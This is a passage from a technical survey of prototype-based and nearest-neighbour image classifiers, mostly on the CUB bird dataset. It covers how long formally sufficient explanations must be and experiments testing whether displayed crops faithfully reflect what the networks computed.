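ProtoPool stores far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet without losing accuracy. With the same ResNet-34 backbone, Rymarczyk and colleagues report 80.3% on CUB with 202 prototypes, against 79.5% for a ProtoPNet with 1,655. ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes in a trained ProtoPNet, reaches only 74.7% with 400. TesNet, which compares vectors by angle, reaches 82.7% with 2,000. How a method reduces the number of prototypes evidently matters more than the number itself. Sharing prototypes may not fully explain ProtoPool's result, because the network also uses a new similarity score.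 The score subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the picture from its maximum, which penalises prototypes that match the background everywhere.

### Facts that guarantee a label

A person shown ten of a model's 2,000 prototypes might ask whether those ten are enough to determine the label. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) makes this question precise. It defines an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about the network's internal representation of an image, such that every image for which the same facts hold gets the same label. The explanation is subset-minimal if dropping any one fact breaks this guarantee.

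A list of the most activated prototypes gives their similarity scores and implies that no unlisted prototype scores higher than the lowest one listed. These two facts may or may not be enough to rule out every other label.

Soria and colleagues illustrate this with an invented network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins by five prototypes.

| Prototype | Similarity to the photograph | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
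|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying and adding gives 47 for the emperor and 115 for the royal penguin. A display of the single best match would show the royal beak, with a convincing score of 8. But a second photograph could have the same royal beak score while its emperor beak scores 6 and its neck patch 7, which would raise the emperor's total to 137 and leave the royal penguin's at 115. The display would show the same match for both photographs, although the model labels them differently.

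The simplest algorithm for finding a sufficient list adds prototypes in order of similarity and runs a worst-case check after each one. For each rival class, the check gives unlisted prototypes that favour the rival the highest score still possible, which is the lowest score on the list, and gives those that favour the predicted class a score of zero. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the list is complete.

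With only the royal beak on the penguin list, the other scores can be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the emperor penguin totals 216 and the royal penguin 120, so the check fails. The next prototype, the emperor neck patch, scores 3. No unlisted prototype can now score above 3, so the worst case is 81 for the emperor and 95 for the royal penguin, and the royal penguin wins. The complete explanation therefore has two facts, and the second is a match with the wrong species. It is included because its score limits how strong the remaining evidence for the emperor can be.

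Another version of the method works with pairs of one latent patch and one prototype. The distances between the prototypes are fixed after training. If a patch is very close to one prototype, the triangle inequality limits how close it can be to any other. The algorithm adds pairs until these limits guarantee the label, then removes any pairs the guarantee doesn't need. On CUB, 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes make 98,000 possible pairs.

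#### How long the complete lists are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet per dataset, with ten prototypes for each class. The lists of most activated prototypes had these average lengths:

| Dataset | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 239 | 217 | 352 |
| Stanford Cars | 25 | 12 | 141 |
| Oxford Pet | 78 | 68 | 123 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41 | 37 | 62 |
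| CIFAR-100 | 897 | 868 | 941 |

On MNIST the average was 8.8. On CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, a guarantee takes about nine tenths of all the prototypes.

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all ProtoPNet explanations are misleading, as they define the term, but the average number of prototypes a correct prediction needs cannot establish that. On Stanford Cars the average is 12, so the ten usually displayed may well be enough for many photographs. The conclusion is much safer on CUB, where the average is more than twenty times the number usually displayed.

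The guarantee is also stricter than real photographs require, because the worst-case check sets each unlisted score separately, and some of the resulting combinations may not correspond to any possible picture. The list is ordered by match strength, but a prototype can match strongly and have little influence on the result. The figure of 239 is therefore the list length at which this method can prove the label, and a shorter proof may exist.

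Patch-prototype pairs do not help much on CUB. In a sample of five photographs per species, correct predictions needed 671 pairs on average, while wrong ones needed all 98,000. Soria and colleagues suggest using the length of an explanation as a sign of uncertainty. The averages for top-activated prototypes, 217 for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones, are consistent with this, but they don't show how well a threshold would separate the two groups.

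#### When ten would be enough

In a simplified ProtoPNet, each species has ten prototypes, and every prototype has weight 1 for its own species and 0 for the rest. If the ten most activated prototypes all belong to the predicted species, they guarantee the label. Their scores add up to at least ten times the lowest of them, and no other species' ten prototypes can add up to more than that.

The argument can fail if even one of the top ten prototypes belongs to a rival species. Suppose nine belong to the predicted species and one to a rival, all with a score of 3. The predicted species then has at least 27 points, but the rival could have as many as 30, because each of its nine unlisted prototypes could add up to 3 points to the 3 it already has. The list has to continue until the scores are too low for the rival to win. On CUB, which has many near-identical sparrows, prototypes of the wrong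 species must often rank high.

Showing the predicted species' own ten prototypes, whatever their rank, gives even less of a guarantee that it outscored the others. The viewer then knows that species' total but not how high the others scored. A perfect match scores about 9.2, so as far as the viewer can tell, a rival's ten prototypes could total 92 points. Showing a few more patches from the predicted species would not help, because the viewer needs to compare its total with the other species' totals.

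### Smaller stores with longer explanations

*Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extended the method to networks that don't measure ordinary straight-line distance. One of these, PIP-Net, treats each channel of its output as a prototype and makes the scores in each cell of the grid add up to 1. Another represents a prototype as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around a point. The sizes of the stored sets below follow from the relative sizes reported in the paper and its use of ten prototypes per class for ProtoPNet.

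| Network on CUB | Stored prototypes | Prototypes needed for a guarantee | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 314 ± 218 | 83.9% |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | about 2,000 | 95 ± 211 | 81.4% |
| TesNet | about 2,000 | 58 ± 156 | 86.8% |
| ProtoPool | about 220 | 67 ± 44 | 82.5% |
| PIP-Net | about 770 | 18 ± 38 | 82.7% |

ProtoPool stores by far the fewest prototypes, but PIP-Net's complete explanations are on average about a quarter as long as ProtoPool's. TesNet stores nine times as many prototypes as ProtoPool and needs slightly fewer per decision (a mean of 58, compared with 67), though this difference is small relative to the spread across photographs. TesNet's spread of 156 implies that most of its explanations are short and a few are extremely long, while ProtoPool's are more uniform in length.

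The likely reason is that scores fall faster down the list in PIP-Net than in ProtoPNet. Every unlisted prototype could score as high as the lowest listed one, so a short list can guarantee the decision when its lowest score is close to zero. In PIP-Net, the scores in each cell sum to 1, so one strong match leaves little for the other prototypes. PIP-Net's weights are also never negative and mostly zero, so each prototype affects few species. ProtoPNet has no such limit, and hundreds of prototypes can match a photograph moderately well.

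Explanation length also depends on the trained model. On CUB, the 2025 ProtoPNet needed 239 prototypes and the 2026 one needed 314, although both were about 84% accurate. The number rose from 78 to 99 on Oxford Pet and fell from 288 to 199 on Oxford Flowers. A single trained network is therefore weak evidence of the typical explanation length for its design.

Soria and colleagues prefer to compare networks by relative size, the share of all possible facts that an explanation uses, because pruning a network would automatically shorten its explanations. But the absolute number matters to someone reading the explanation. Although ProtoPool needs 30.5% of its store and TesNet 2.9%, a reader has to go through roughly 60 items for either network.

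### What a complete explanation of kNN contains

The kNN stores the most examples in this comparison but, by the same standard, has a short complete explanation. The label follows from the species of the 20 nearest photographs and the fact that the other 5,974 are further away. Those other photographs add nothing to the vote, whereas in ProtoPNet a prototype with a middling score still adds points. However, each of the 20 items is a whole photograph, which takes longer to look at than a patch.

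The usual display falls well short of this list. Five neighbours from the predicted species cannot guarantee the result of a vote among 20, because the other 15 might all belong to one other species. Eleven from the same species would be enough. If the winner has fewer than 11 votes, the explanation must also include the votes for other species. For example, a species can win with six votes when three others have five, five and four, and a viewer would then need all 20 labels to rule out a tie. A line of text giving the vote count would provide this information without extra photographs.

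*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for a class to win when there are two classes and k is odd. Apart from ties, which the paper settles in favour of one class, the winner must have (k + 1)/2 examples that are each closer to the input than all but at most (k − 1)/2 of the other class's examples. In the toy kNN above, k is 3, so the redcap needs two such photographs and one barwing is allowed to be closer. The redcap wins through photographs 1 and 3, the further of which is at a distance of 0.051. Of the two barwings, photograph 4 is closer than that and photograph 5, at 0.143, is further away.

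Photographs 1 and 3 show only the redcap half of the condition. If photograph 5 were at 0.03 instead, the two redcaps would be as similar to the new bird as before, but the barwing would win two votes to one. A viewer who sees only the winner's neighbours cannot tell how close the other class came to winning.

#### Which features of the input matter

Barceló and colleagues argue that whole examples with hundreds or thousands of features can be too complex to serve as explanations, and they study sets of input features instead. A sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the label whatever values the other features take.

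In one of their examples, an input has three yes-or-no features, all "no". The third feature alone is a sufficient reason, and so are the first two together. Both sets are minimal because removing any feature would make them insufficient, but only the one-feature set is the smallest possible.

Finding the smallest set is NP-hard for every odd k and every distance in the study, which means that no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Finding a minimal set is easier, and how much easier depends on the distance:

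- With ordinary Euclidean distance, an algorithm can find one in polynomial time for any fixed k, because the inputs closer to one example than to another lie on one side of a flat boundary. The running time still grows very steeply with k.
- With the sum of absolute differences, or with a count of differing yes-or-no features, it is feasible for k = 1. From k = 3, even checking whether a given set is sufficient is intractable in general.

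Hard problems of this kind can sometimes be solved in practice. For k = 1, standard solvers found explanations in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. In another test, on MNIST digits, Barceló and colleagues found that changing 13 of 784 pixels made the classifier label a 4 as a 9, and those pixels marked a recognisable difference between the two shapes.

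These results don't transfer directly to bird photographs. The kNN on CUB compares embeddings of 2,048 numbers, so a sufficient reason would be a list of embedding numbers that nobody can interpret. The Euclidean algorithm would also be impractically slow with k near 20.

### Keeping fewer whole photographs

A designer can shrink a kNN's store without learning prototypes by keeping only some of the training cases. If the remaining set is small enough, an expert can check every case for wrong labels or misleading backgrounds before anyone uses the classifier. At ten seconds per photograph, looking through 200 photographs would take about half an hour, while CUB's full training set would take more than 16 hours.

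Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, choose the cases by covering. They draw a ball of a fixed radius around each candidate, so that it covers all training examples within that distance. A good set covers as many examples of its own class as possible, covers few from other classes, and has few members. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so they use a greedy algorithm. At each step it adds the candidate with the largest value of

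gain = newly covered examples of its class − covered examples of other classes − λ

and it stops when no candidate has a positive gain. The constant λ is the cost of one more prototype. They usually set it to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so that it only breaks ties. A new input gets the class of its nearest prototype.

A radius of 0.06 in cosine distance reduces the five photographs of the toy example to two. Photograph 3 covers all three redcaps and no barwing, for a gain of 3 − 0 − 0.2 = 2.8. Photograph 2 has the same gain, but photograph 1 gains only 1.8 because its ball also includes a barwing. Of the two barwings, photograph 5 covers both and no redcap, for a gain of 1.8, while photograph 4 gains only 0.8 because its ball also includes a redcap. If the tie is broken in favor of photograph 3, the store becomes photographs 3 and 5. The new bird is still classified as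 a redcap, because its distance is 0.051 to photograph 3 and 0.143 to photograph 5.

The label stays the same, but the decision now looks much safer than it was. The algorithm dropped photograph 4, the barwing at a distance of 0.019, from the store because it resembles a redcap, and that resemblance was the best available warning that this prediction might be wrong.

Bien and Tibshirani show the first 88 prototypes that their method selects from 7,291 handwritten digits taken from postal addresses. It picks many more zeros than ones, although the training set has about the same number of each, because people write zeros in more ways. It includes sevens with and without a serif and avoids sevens that look like ones. A selection with equal numbers per class, such as ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for every species, cannot give more prototypes to classes that vary more.

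MMD-critic, which Kim and colleagues published in 2016, selects cases whose overall distribution resembles that of the data. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes the quantity that the method makes as small as possible, the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (average similarity among prototypes) − 2 × (average similarity between prototypes and data) + (average similarity among data)

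The first term penalises near-duplicates, the middle term rewards cases from crowded regions, and the last term does not depend on the selection. The algorithm starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the case that lowers the total most.

Averages mostly reflect common cases, so MMD-critic also selects "criticisms", which are real cases that the prototypes represent poorly. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes an application to CIFAR in which the criticisms for aeroplanes included unusual shapes and planes on a white background. A reader can infer from these that most planes in the collection are passenger aircraft in the sky, and that a classifier might rely on the sky. *SAMOSA* (2025) reports that in the pilot study for MMD-critic, people classified most accurately when they saw both prototypes and criticisms.

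Any such selection depends on the features used to measure similarity. *IDEAL* (Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, 2025) derives prototypes from the training data in the feature space of a large pretrained network, without having to train the network further. Because the feature space stays fixed, the choice of network is critical. The switch from ImageNet to iNaturalist features, which sharply raised kNN accuracy on CUB, would also change which photographs count as near-duplicates and which as exceptions.

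#### Accuracy with few cases

On CUB, kNN with its full store of 5,994 photographs reaches 85.46% accuracy using features from iNaturalist. Rymarczyk and colleagues report 85.5% for ProtoPool, which uses 202 part-prototypes and a network also pretrained on iNaturalist. A thirtyfold reduction is therefore possible without a loss of accuracy, but ProtoPool trains its network further on CUB and compares parts of images, so the match does not show that 202 whole photographs would be as accurate.

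A small model's accuracy can depend heavily on which training examples it uses. In *Data Selection*, Ghose (2022) trained old, simple models on examples chosen by an algorithm that learns which ones to sample by measuring accuracy on held-out data. For classifiers with few prototypes, the improvement across five datasets was statistically significant (p = 0.00017), and the old method became competitive with specialised ones. None of the five datasets consists of photographs, and some of the competing methods use synthetic prototypes, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using only real, whole cases.

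### What happens to rare cases

Suppose one training photograph shows a gull in juvenile plumage and all the others of its species show adults. How the method treats exceptions determines whether a later photograph of a juvenile will have a close match.

Condensed nearest neighbour would probably keep the juvenile, since it adds examples that the current store misclassifies. Error editing, which Wilson introduced in 1972, would probably delete it. According to Zubek and Kuncheva, editing removes every training example that its own k nearest neighbours misclassify. This is meant to remove mislabelled and noisy examples, but the algorithm can't distinguish them from correctly labelled examples of unusual birds.

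The covering method lies in between. If no photograph of another species falls within the juvenile's ball, adding the juvenile as a prototype has a positive gain of 1 − λ, so it is eventually added. If even one juvenile of another species is inside the ball, the gain is negative, and the bird stays uncovered unless another prototype covers it. The exceptions the method loses are those that resemble another class, for which a viewer would most want to see a precedent. Isolated exceptions also come last in the greedy order, so anyone who looks only at the first 88 prototypes will miss them.

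A criticism would draw a person's attention to the juvenile, but the classifier gains a close match only if it also compares new photographs with the criticisms. Zubek and Kuncheva recount a similar argument in psychology, where supporters of exemplar theories objected that people who remembered only prototypes could not learn to categorise exceptions. Prototypes alone also omit how much a category varies. A sphere halfway in size between a watermelon and a basketball is more likely to be a watermelon, because watermelons vary more in size.

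Storing every training example, as one EEG classifier does after its designers gave up compression, solves only part of the problem. In a kNN with k = 20, a stored photograph of a juvenile bird may be the nearest neighbour of a new juvenile, but it still gets only one of the 20 votes. If the other votes go to another species, the classifier misidentifies the bird, and a display that shows only examples of the winning species omits the one photograph that could have revealed the mistake.

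## Tests of whether the displayed examples show what the model used

A display can mislead even if it includes every important unit, because the crop shown for a part-prototype may not match what the model compared. Several groups have tested these crops by altering the photographs or the networks and measuring what changed.

### From a grid of scores to a crop

ProtoPNet enlarges its similarity map from 49 values to 224 by 224 pixels by interpolating smoothly between them. It then draws a rectangle that encloses the 5% of pixels with the highest values, about 2,500 out of 50,176. The same steps produce the crops of both the new photograph and the training photograph that illustrates the prototype. ProtoTree sets every cell except the best match to zero before enlarging the map.

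A cell's score can depend on pixels far from the 32 by 32 pixel square that the cell corresponds to by position, but the procedure assumes that the score comes from the pixels in and around that square. A convolutional network computes each cell from a small window of cells in the previous layer, usually 3 by 3, so the region of the photograph that can affect a cell, its receptive field, grows with every layer. It grows fastest in the late layers, where neighbouring cells are 16 or 32 pixels apart. Adding up the windows in ResNet-34 gives a receptive field 899 pixels wide, four times the width of the photograph, so even a corner cell can depend on any pixel.

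A small share of these pixels usually has most of the influence, but the enlarged map does not show which ones. Enlarging the map does not use the network's weights, so two networks with the same 7 by 7 map would get the same crop even if different pixels had produced their scores. Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

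If a crop marks the right pixels, removing them should destroy the match. Xu-Darme and colleagues ranked the pixels of each photograph by their importance to a prototype, masked the highest-ranked ones in steps of 0.1% of the image, up to 2%, and recomputed the similarity at the cell that had matched best:

remaining share = similarity after masking / similarity before masking

They compared three rankings. The first is the enlarged map. The second, SmoothGrad, measures how strongly the score responds to small changes in each pixel, averaged over ten noisy copies of the photograph. The third, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), traces the score back through the network. The table gives the average remaining share over all masking steps (lower is better), calculated from their results for test photographs and networks built on ResNet-50.

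| Network and dataset | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, CUB | 71.0% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet, Stanford Cars | 88.0% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| ProtoTree, CUB | 95.0% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| ProtoTree, Stanford Cars | 90.5% | 84.0% | 71.0% |

In ProtoTree on CUB, masking the pixels that the ordinary display ranks highest reduces the match by only 5%. The gap between the rankings is smallest for ProtoPNet on CUB, probably because those photographs were already cropped to the bird, which makes the important pixels easy to find.

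PRP leaves more than 60% of the similarity in every row, partly because of the 2% limit. Xu-Darme and colleagues masked up to 10% of each training photograph that illustrates a prototype. When they followed the PRP ranking, similarity fell below a fifth of its original value after they had masked less than 2% of the image for ProtoPNet and about 7% for ProtoTree. A ProtoTree prototype therefore seems to depend on a much larger region.

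Misplaced crops can make a sound model look faulty. Xu-Darme and colleagues used CUB's bird outlines to count the cases in which less than 5% of the highlighted pixels fell on the bird. With the enlarged map, this was true of 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matched regions in test photographs, so someone inspecting the ordinary crops would have concluded that the tree classified birds largely by branches and sky. With PRP, both figures dropped to 0.5%, which amounts to one prototype in the first case.

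ProtoPNet's apparent background matches do not disappear in the same way. With ResNet-50, they fell only from 8.8% to 8.0% of matched regions in test photographs. With VGG-19, an older network, they fell from 23.3% to 16.6%.

A defender can reply that the fault lies in the method used to draw the region rather than in the classifier, and that a better method fixes it without retraining. The results for ProtoTree largely support this. Xu-Darme and colleagues accept that such models may classify an image correctly for the right reasons and still show the wrong region. But they argue that a decision based on distances between latent patches is not explainable by design, because some matches remain unintelligible even when the region is correct.

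### Tracing a score back to its pixels

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, developed PRP as a replacement for the enlarged map. It starts with the similarity score of the best-matching cell and divides it among the numbers that make up that cell's latent patch, 128 in their network. If z is the latent patch and p the prototype, the share of number c is proportional to

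1 / ((z_c − p_c)² + ε)

so the numbers on which the two vectors agree most closely receive the most. PRP then works backwards one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions, until the whole score is spread over the pixels.

Dividing the score among features according to how closely they match is a design choice, and it can produce odd results. In the toy example above, the redcap head prototype is (0.8, 0.1) and the new bird's head is (0.9, 0.1), where the first number stands for redness and the second for striping. Both heads are very red and hardly striped. With ε at 0.0001, PRP gives 99% of the score to striping and 1% to redness, because the two vectors match exactly on striping. A PRP map is therefore also an interpretation of the score and needs its own test.

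Gautam and colleagues ran the reverse of the deletion test, starting with a random image and inserting pixels from a real photograph in order of importance. Averaged over 50 photographs of stop signs, the similarity scores rose faster when the pixels were ranked by PRP than when they were ranked by the enlarged map. Together with the deletion results, this is good evidence that PRP is the more accurate of the two.

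### A shortcut hidden by the crops

Gautam and colleagues also planted a shortcut in the training data to see whether the ordinary crops would expose it. They used the LISA traffic-sign dataset, grouped into five classes, and added a yellow square resembling a sticky note to every stop sign in the training set. They then trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class. In the crops, only two of the ten stop-sign prototypes, numbers 6 and 8, seemed to include part of the square, so Gautam and colleagues removed those two and refitted the last layer.

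| Network | Stop signs recognised with the square | Stop signs recognised without it |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 100% | 6.5% |
| Prototypes 6 and 8 removed | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| Last layer refitted | 88.8% | 38.2% |

After refitting, the network has only the eight stop-sign prototypes whose crops looked clean, yet it recognises 88.8% of the signs with the square and 38.2% of those without it. The two test sets differ only in the square, so the remaining prototypes must respond to it too. This conclusion doesn't rely on PRP or any other heat map.

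In a milder version, only half of the training stop signs had the square. The network recognised 94.6% of clean signs, so it had also learned real sign features. The crops pointed to prototypes 4 and 9, but removing those prototypes left accuracy on signs with the square at 100%. PRP maps marked the square for all ten prototypes, though only weakly for three.

In another version, Gautam and colleagues simulated sabotage by putting the square on 15% of the stop signs and labelling those signs as speed limits. The trained network recognised 1% of stop signs with the square. Only one speed-limit prototype visibly included the square. Removing that prototype raised the recognition rate to 6.5%, but refitting lowered it to 2.5%.

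Chen and colleagues proposed removing unwanted background prototypes after training. That remedy fails if the crops do not identify all the prototypes involved. Gautam and colleagues instead recommend removing the contaminated photographs and retraining. Their method computes a PRP map of each photograph for every prototype of the class, then sorts the photographs into two groups by these maps. When half of the stop signs had the square, the best sorting algorithm separated the photographs perfectly. When 20% had it, the algorithm sorted 98% of them correctly. An older method that uses one heat map per photograph sorted 65% and 73% correctly. But the sorting always produces two groups, even for a clean class, so a person still has to look at the groups and decide whether the difference is a fault.

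### Similarities that people do not notice

A correctly placed crop explains a match only if the network's measure of similarity agrees with the viewer's. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this on ProtoPNets trained on CUB. They looked for patches that the network matches but a person would not, and for patches that look the same to a person but that the network does not match.

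For the first direction, they added noise to a photograph, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which people hardly notice. An algorithm with access to the network's weights adjusted the noise over 40 steps to lower a prototype's similarity at its original location and raise it somewhere else. In their examples, the network still classified the species correctly, but a head prototype matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than it originally had for the head.

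The attack was repeated on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. It counted as a success if any of the five moved, which happened for 99.5% of photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that deliberately constructed noise can make an explanation absurd while the label stays correct, so checking accuracy gives no warning. They agree that vulnerability to such noise is well known, and it is not a special weakness of prototypes, since nearly all neural networks share it. They also tried the standard remedy, training on images with such noise. This cut the noise's success rate to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and 27.0% for ResNet-34, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 percentage points, to 56.3% and 58.8%.

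In the second experiment, which needed no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if a dataset came from two sources. Compression leaves marks that people barely see. With ResNet-34, the network classified 82.1% of test photographs correctly when they had the same pattern of compression as the training photographs, and 46.1% when they had none. The matched crops showed ordinary bird parts in both cases and gave no sign that the compression marks had contributed to the score.

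This fault can be reduced with much less loss of accuracy. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed randomly chosen photographs of all species during training, the ResNet-34 version scored 76.6% on the partly compressed test set and 77.7% on the original one. The latter is about two points below the 79.6% scored by their normally trained network. The similarity scores also became steadier, though not completely steady.

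Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They note that a viewer can easily tell when a model has matched a bird's head to a stomach. They worry more about medical images, where the viewer may be using the explanation to learn what matters.

### Colour, shape or texture

A crop of a red webbed foot could stand for redness, for webbing or for both. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, devised a way to find out by changing one property of a photograph at a time. They shifted its hue, reduced its saturation or contrast, warped its shapes with a wave pattern, or smoothed away fine texture. They tuned the strength of each change so that all five moved the network's latent patches by the same average distance. The importance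 of a property for one match is then

importance = similarity to the original photograph − similarity to the altered photograph

with both similarities measured at the same cell. To describe a prototype in general, they averaged its importance scores over the training photographs, giving more weight to photographs that matched it well. Without the weighting, the many photographs that do not contain the part would make every property look unimportant.

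They applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and 78.3% accuracy on CUB. Contrast and saturation usually had modest effects. The effects of hue, shape and texture varied far more between prototypes, with hue varying most, so a viewer cannot assume that the same characteristics matter for every prototype. For the webbed-foot prototype, hue mattered and shape hardly did, and the best matches from other species were birds with red feet. A prototype that appeared to show a red eye depended little on hue, and its best matches had dark eyes with light and dark stripes around them.

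Near-identical crops can also represent different visual features. Among the white pelican's prototypes, two depended mainly on hue, one on texture, and another on shape and contrast. Other prototypes were redundant. Of the 9,000 possible pairs of prototypes from the same species, 63 were identical and another 93 were very close, mostly with similar importance scores.

The proposed remedy is to print these scores next to the crop, so that a viewer can see that the foot matched by its colour. The scores have limits, because smoothing texture can also blur a shape, and testing one property at a time misses cases where a match depends on two together. There is no list of correct answers to check the scores against, so the evidence for them comes from examples such as the red feet. The alterations also apply to the whole photograph, so the test can identify which property produced a match but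 not where in the photograph it is.

### Whether a prototype keeps its meaning

If a prototype stands for a head, it should match heads in most photographs of its species. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured this with a consistency score based on the 15 body parts marked in CUB. They centred a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the peak of the prototype's enlarged activation map in every test photograph of its species, and recorded which body parts fell inside. A prototype counts as consistent if the same part falls inside the box in at least 80% of the photographs.

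Their stability score measures how often the box contains exactly the same parts after they add random noise to the photograph. These are the results with ResNet-34:

| Network | Consistent prototypes | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
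| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Network by Huang and colleagues | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

Across five backbones, between 15.1% and 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent. Labelling a ProtoPNet prototype "head" or "wing" from a single crop would therefore usually be wrong.

A low score may reflect either an inconsistent prototype or a misplaced map, because the box is centred on the same enlarged map that failed the deletion test. ProtoTree's maps did especially badly in that test, so its prototypes may be more consistent than its score of 10% indicates. A part that is hidden in more than a fifth of a species' photographs, such as the legs of a swimming bird, also cannot satisfy the 80% rule. But the box covers a tenth of the picture and often contains several parts, which makes the rule easier to satisfy.

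Huang and colleagues changed the design in response to the fault. They began with a revised ProtoPNet that compares vectors by inner product instead of distance and penalises similar prototypes within a species. This raised consistency from 15.1% to 52.9%. Letting each prototype count only towards its own species then raised it to 67.5%. Finally, training the deep layers to keep the spatial pattern of the early layers, which have smaller receptive fields, raised it to 70.6%.

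More accurate networks generally had higher scores, so consistency did not require giving up accuracy. There were exceptions, such as TesNet with VGG-19, which was more accurate than ProtoPNet but slightly less stable.

### What a newer design has improved

In 2023, Sacha, Jura and colleagues published a benchmark for the spatial misalignment of crops. It reverses the deletion test by leaving the displayed box alone and disturbing everything outside it. If the box contains all the relevant pixels, neither the box nor the score should change much. Two of the measures are

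location change = 1 − (area shared by the old and new boxes) / (area covered by either box)

similarity change = |old score − new score| / old score

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) applied 22 measures to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, including these measures with mild random noise outside the box. They trained each network four times on a ResNet-50 backbone and drew all regions with PRP instead of the enlarged map. The misalignment test covers CUB only.

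The regions matched the computation best in PIP-Net and second best in ProtoPNet, whose matches moved more when the surroundings changed. ProtoPool's regions were the least reliable. PRP therefore does not correct misalignment by itself. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that PRP works well only when the network has learned clearly separate features, because otherwise each score depends on broad areas of the picture outside the highlighted region.

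PIP-Net was also the steadiest under small changes in colour, noise, blur and compression, applied together. This is because its training makes two altered versions of each photograph and rewards the network for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype. PIP-Net therefore learns to ignore the kind of change that disrupted ProtoPNet in the JPEG experiment. Schlinge and colleagues trained all three networks with altered colours and shapes, so PIP-Net's advantage comes from its training objective and not merely from more varied photographs.

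Other faults have hardly changed. Prototypes in ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net all tended to cover several body parts instead of one. PIP-Net did only slightly better than the other two, on a measure adapted from Huang and colleagues whose scores can't be compared with theirs. PIP-Net and ProtoPool highlighted more background on CUB than ProtoPNet did. Schlinge and colleagues attribute this to sharing prototypes between species, since many species have the same sky or foliage behind them.

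Chen and colleagues' pruning step removed about 108 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy on CUB from 70.2% to 69.1%, but barely changed the overlap with the background. Even correct crops would be only a small part of the evidence, as the abductive explanations above also suggest. In ProtoPNet, an average of 1,348 prototypes per CUB photograph scored at least a tenth as high as the best match, compared with 68 in PIP-Net.

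The comparison may underrate all three designs. Accuracy on the bird and car datasets was 5 to 10 points lower than originally reported, and Schlinge and colleagues ran PIP-Net with a 7 by 7 grid instead of its usual 28 by 28, whose cells are only 8 pixels apart. PIP-Net dates from 2023, so the evaluation shows progress since ProtoPNet but doesn't cover the most recent designs.

### The same questions about retrieved photographs

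A kNN display shows whole training images, so there is no crop that could be in the wrong place. Xu-Darme and colleagues left whole-image prototypes out of their study because the link between one vector and one full image is trivial.

The display is therefore faithful about which case the classifier used and how that case voted, but the viewer still has to guess what made the case similar. If u₁ to u₄₉ are the latent patches averaged in the new photograph's embedding u, and v₁ to v₄₉ are those of a stored photograph, the product at the heart of cosine similarity is

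u · v = (1/49²) × the sum of uᵢ · vⱼ over all pairs of cells i and j

Every cell of one photograph is compared with every cell of the other, and all 2,401 products count. For example, a cell showing the head is compared with cells showing the head, wing, branch and sky.

In the toy example, the stored case most similar to the new photograph is photograph 1, with the embedding (0.4, 0.3). Multiplying this embedding by each of the new photograph's four cells gives 0.39 for the head, 0.28 for the wing, and 0.10 and 0.07 for the two background cells. The background therefore contributes 20% of the similarity. A viewer who sees photograph 1 in full would probably attribute all of the similarity to the bird, and could not tell if the background's share were 80%. This is a real risk, since kNN does make errors because of backgrounds.

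An unmarked photograph also doesn't show which similarities the model used. If the neighbour has the same bill, posture and kind of perch as the new bird, the viewer may take all three as reasons for the classification. A whole photograph can hardly be wrong about what the model used, because it is much less specific than a crop. A designer could make it more specific by marking the cells with the largest products, but each cell has a wide receptive field, so the marks would need the same tests as ProtoPNet's crops.

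None of the experiments described here, from Nauta and colleagues (2020) to Schlinge and colleagues (2025), used a retrieval classifier. Some of the tests would be uninformative for whole photographs, while others would be as informative as they are for prototypes.

| Test | Networks in these experiments | What it could measure for kNN |
|---|---|---|
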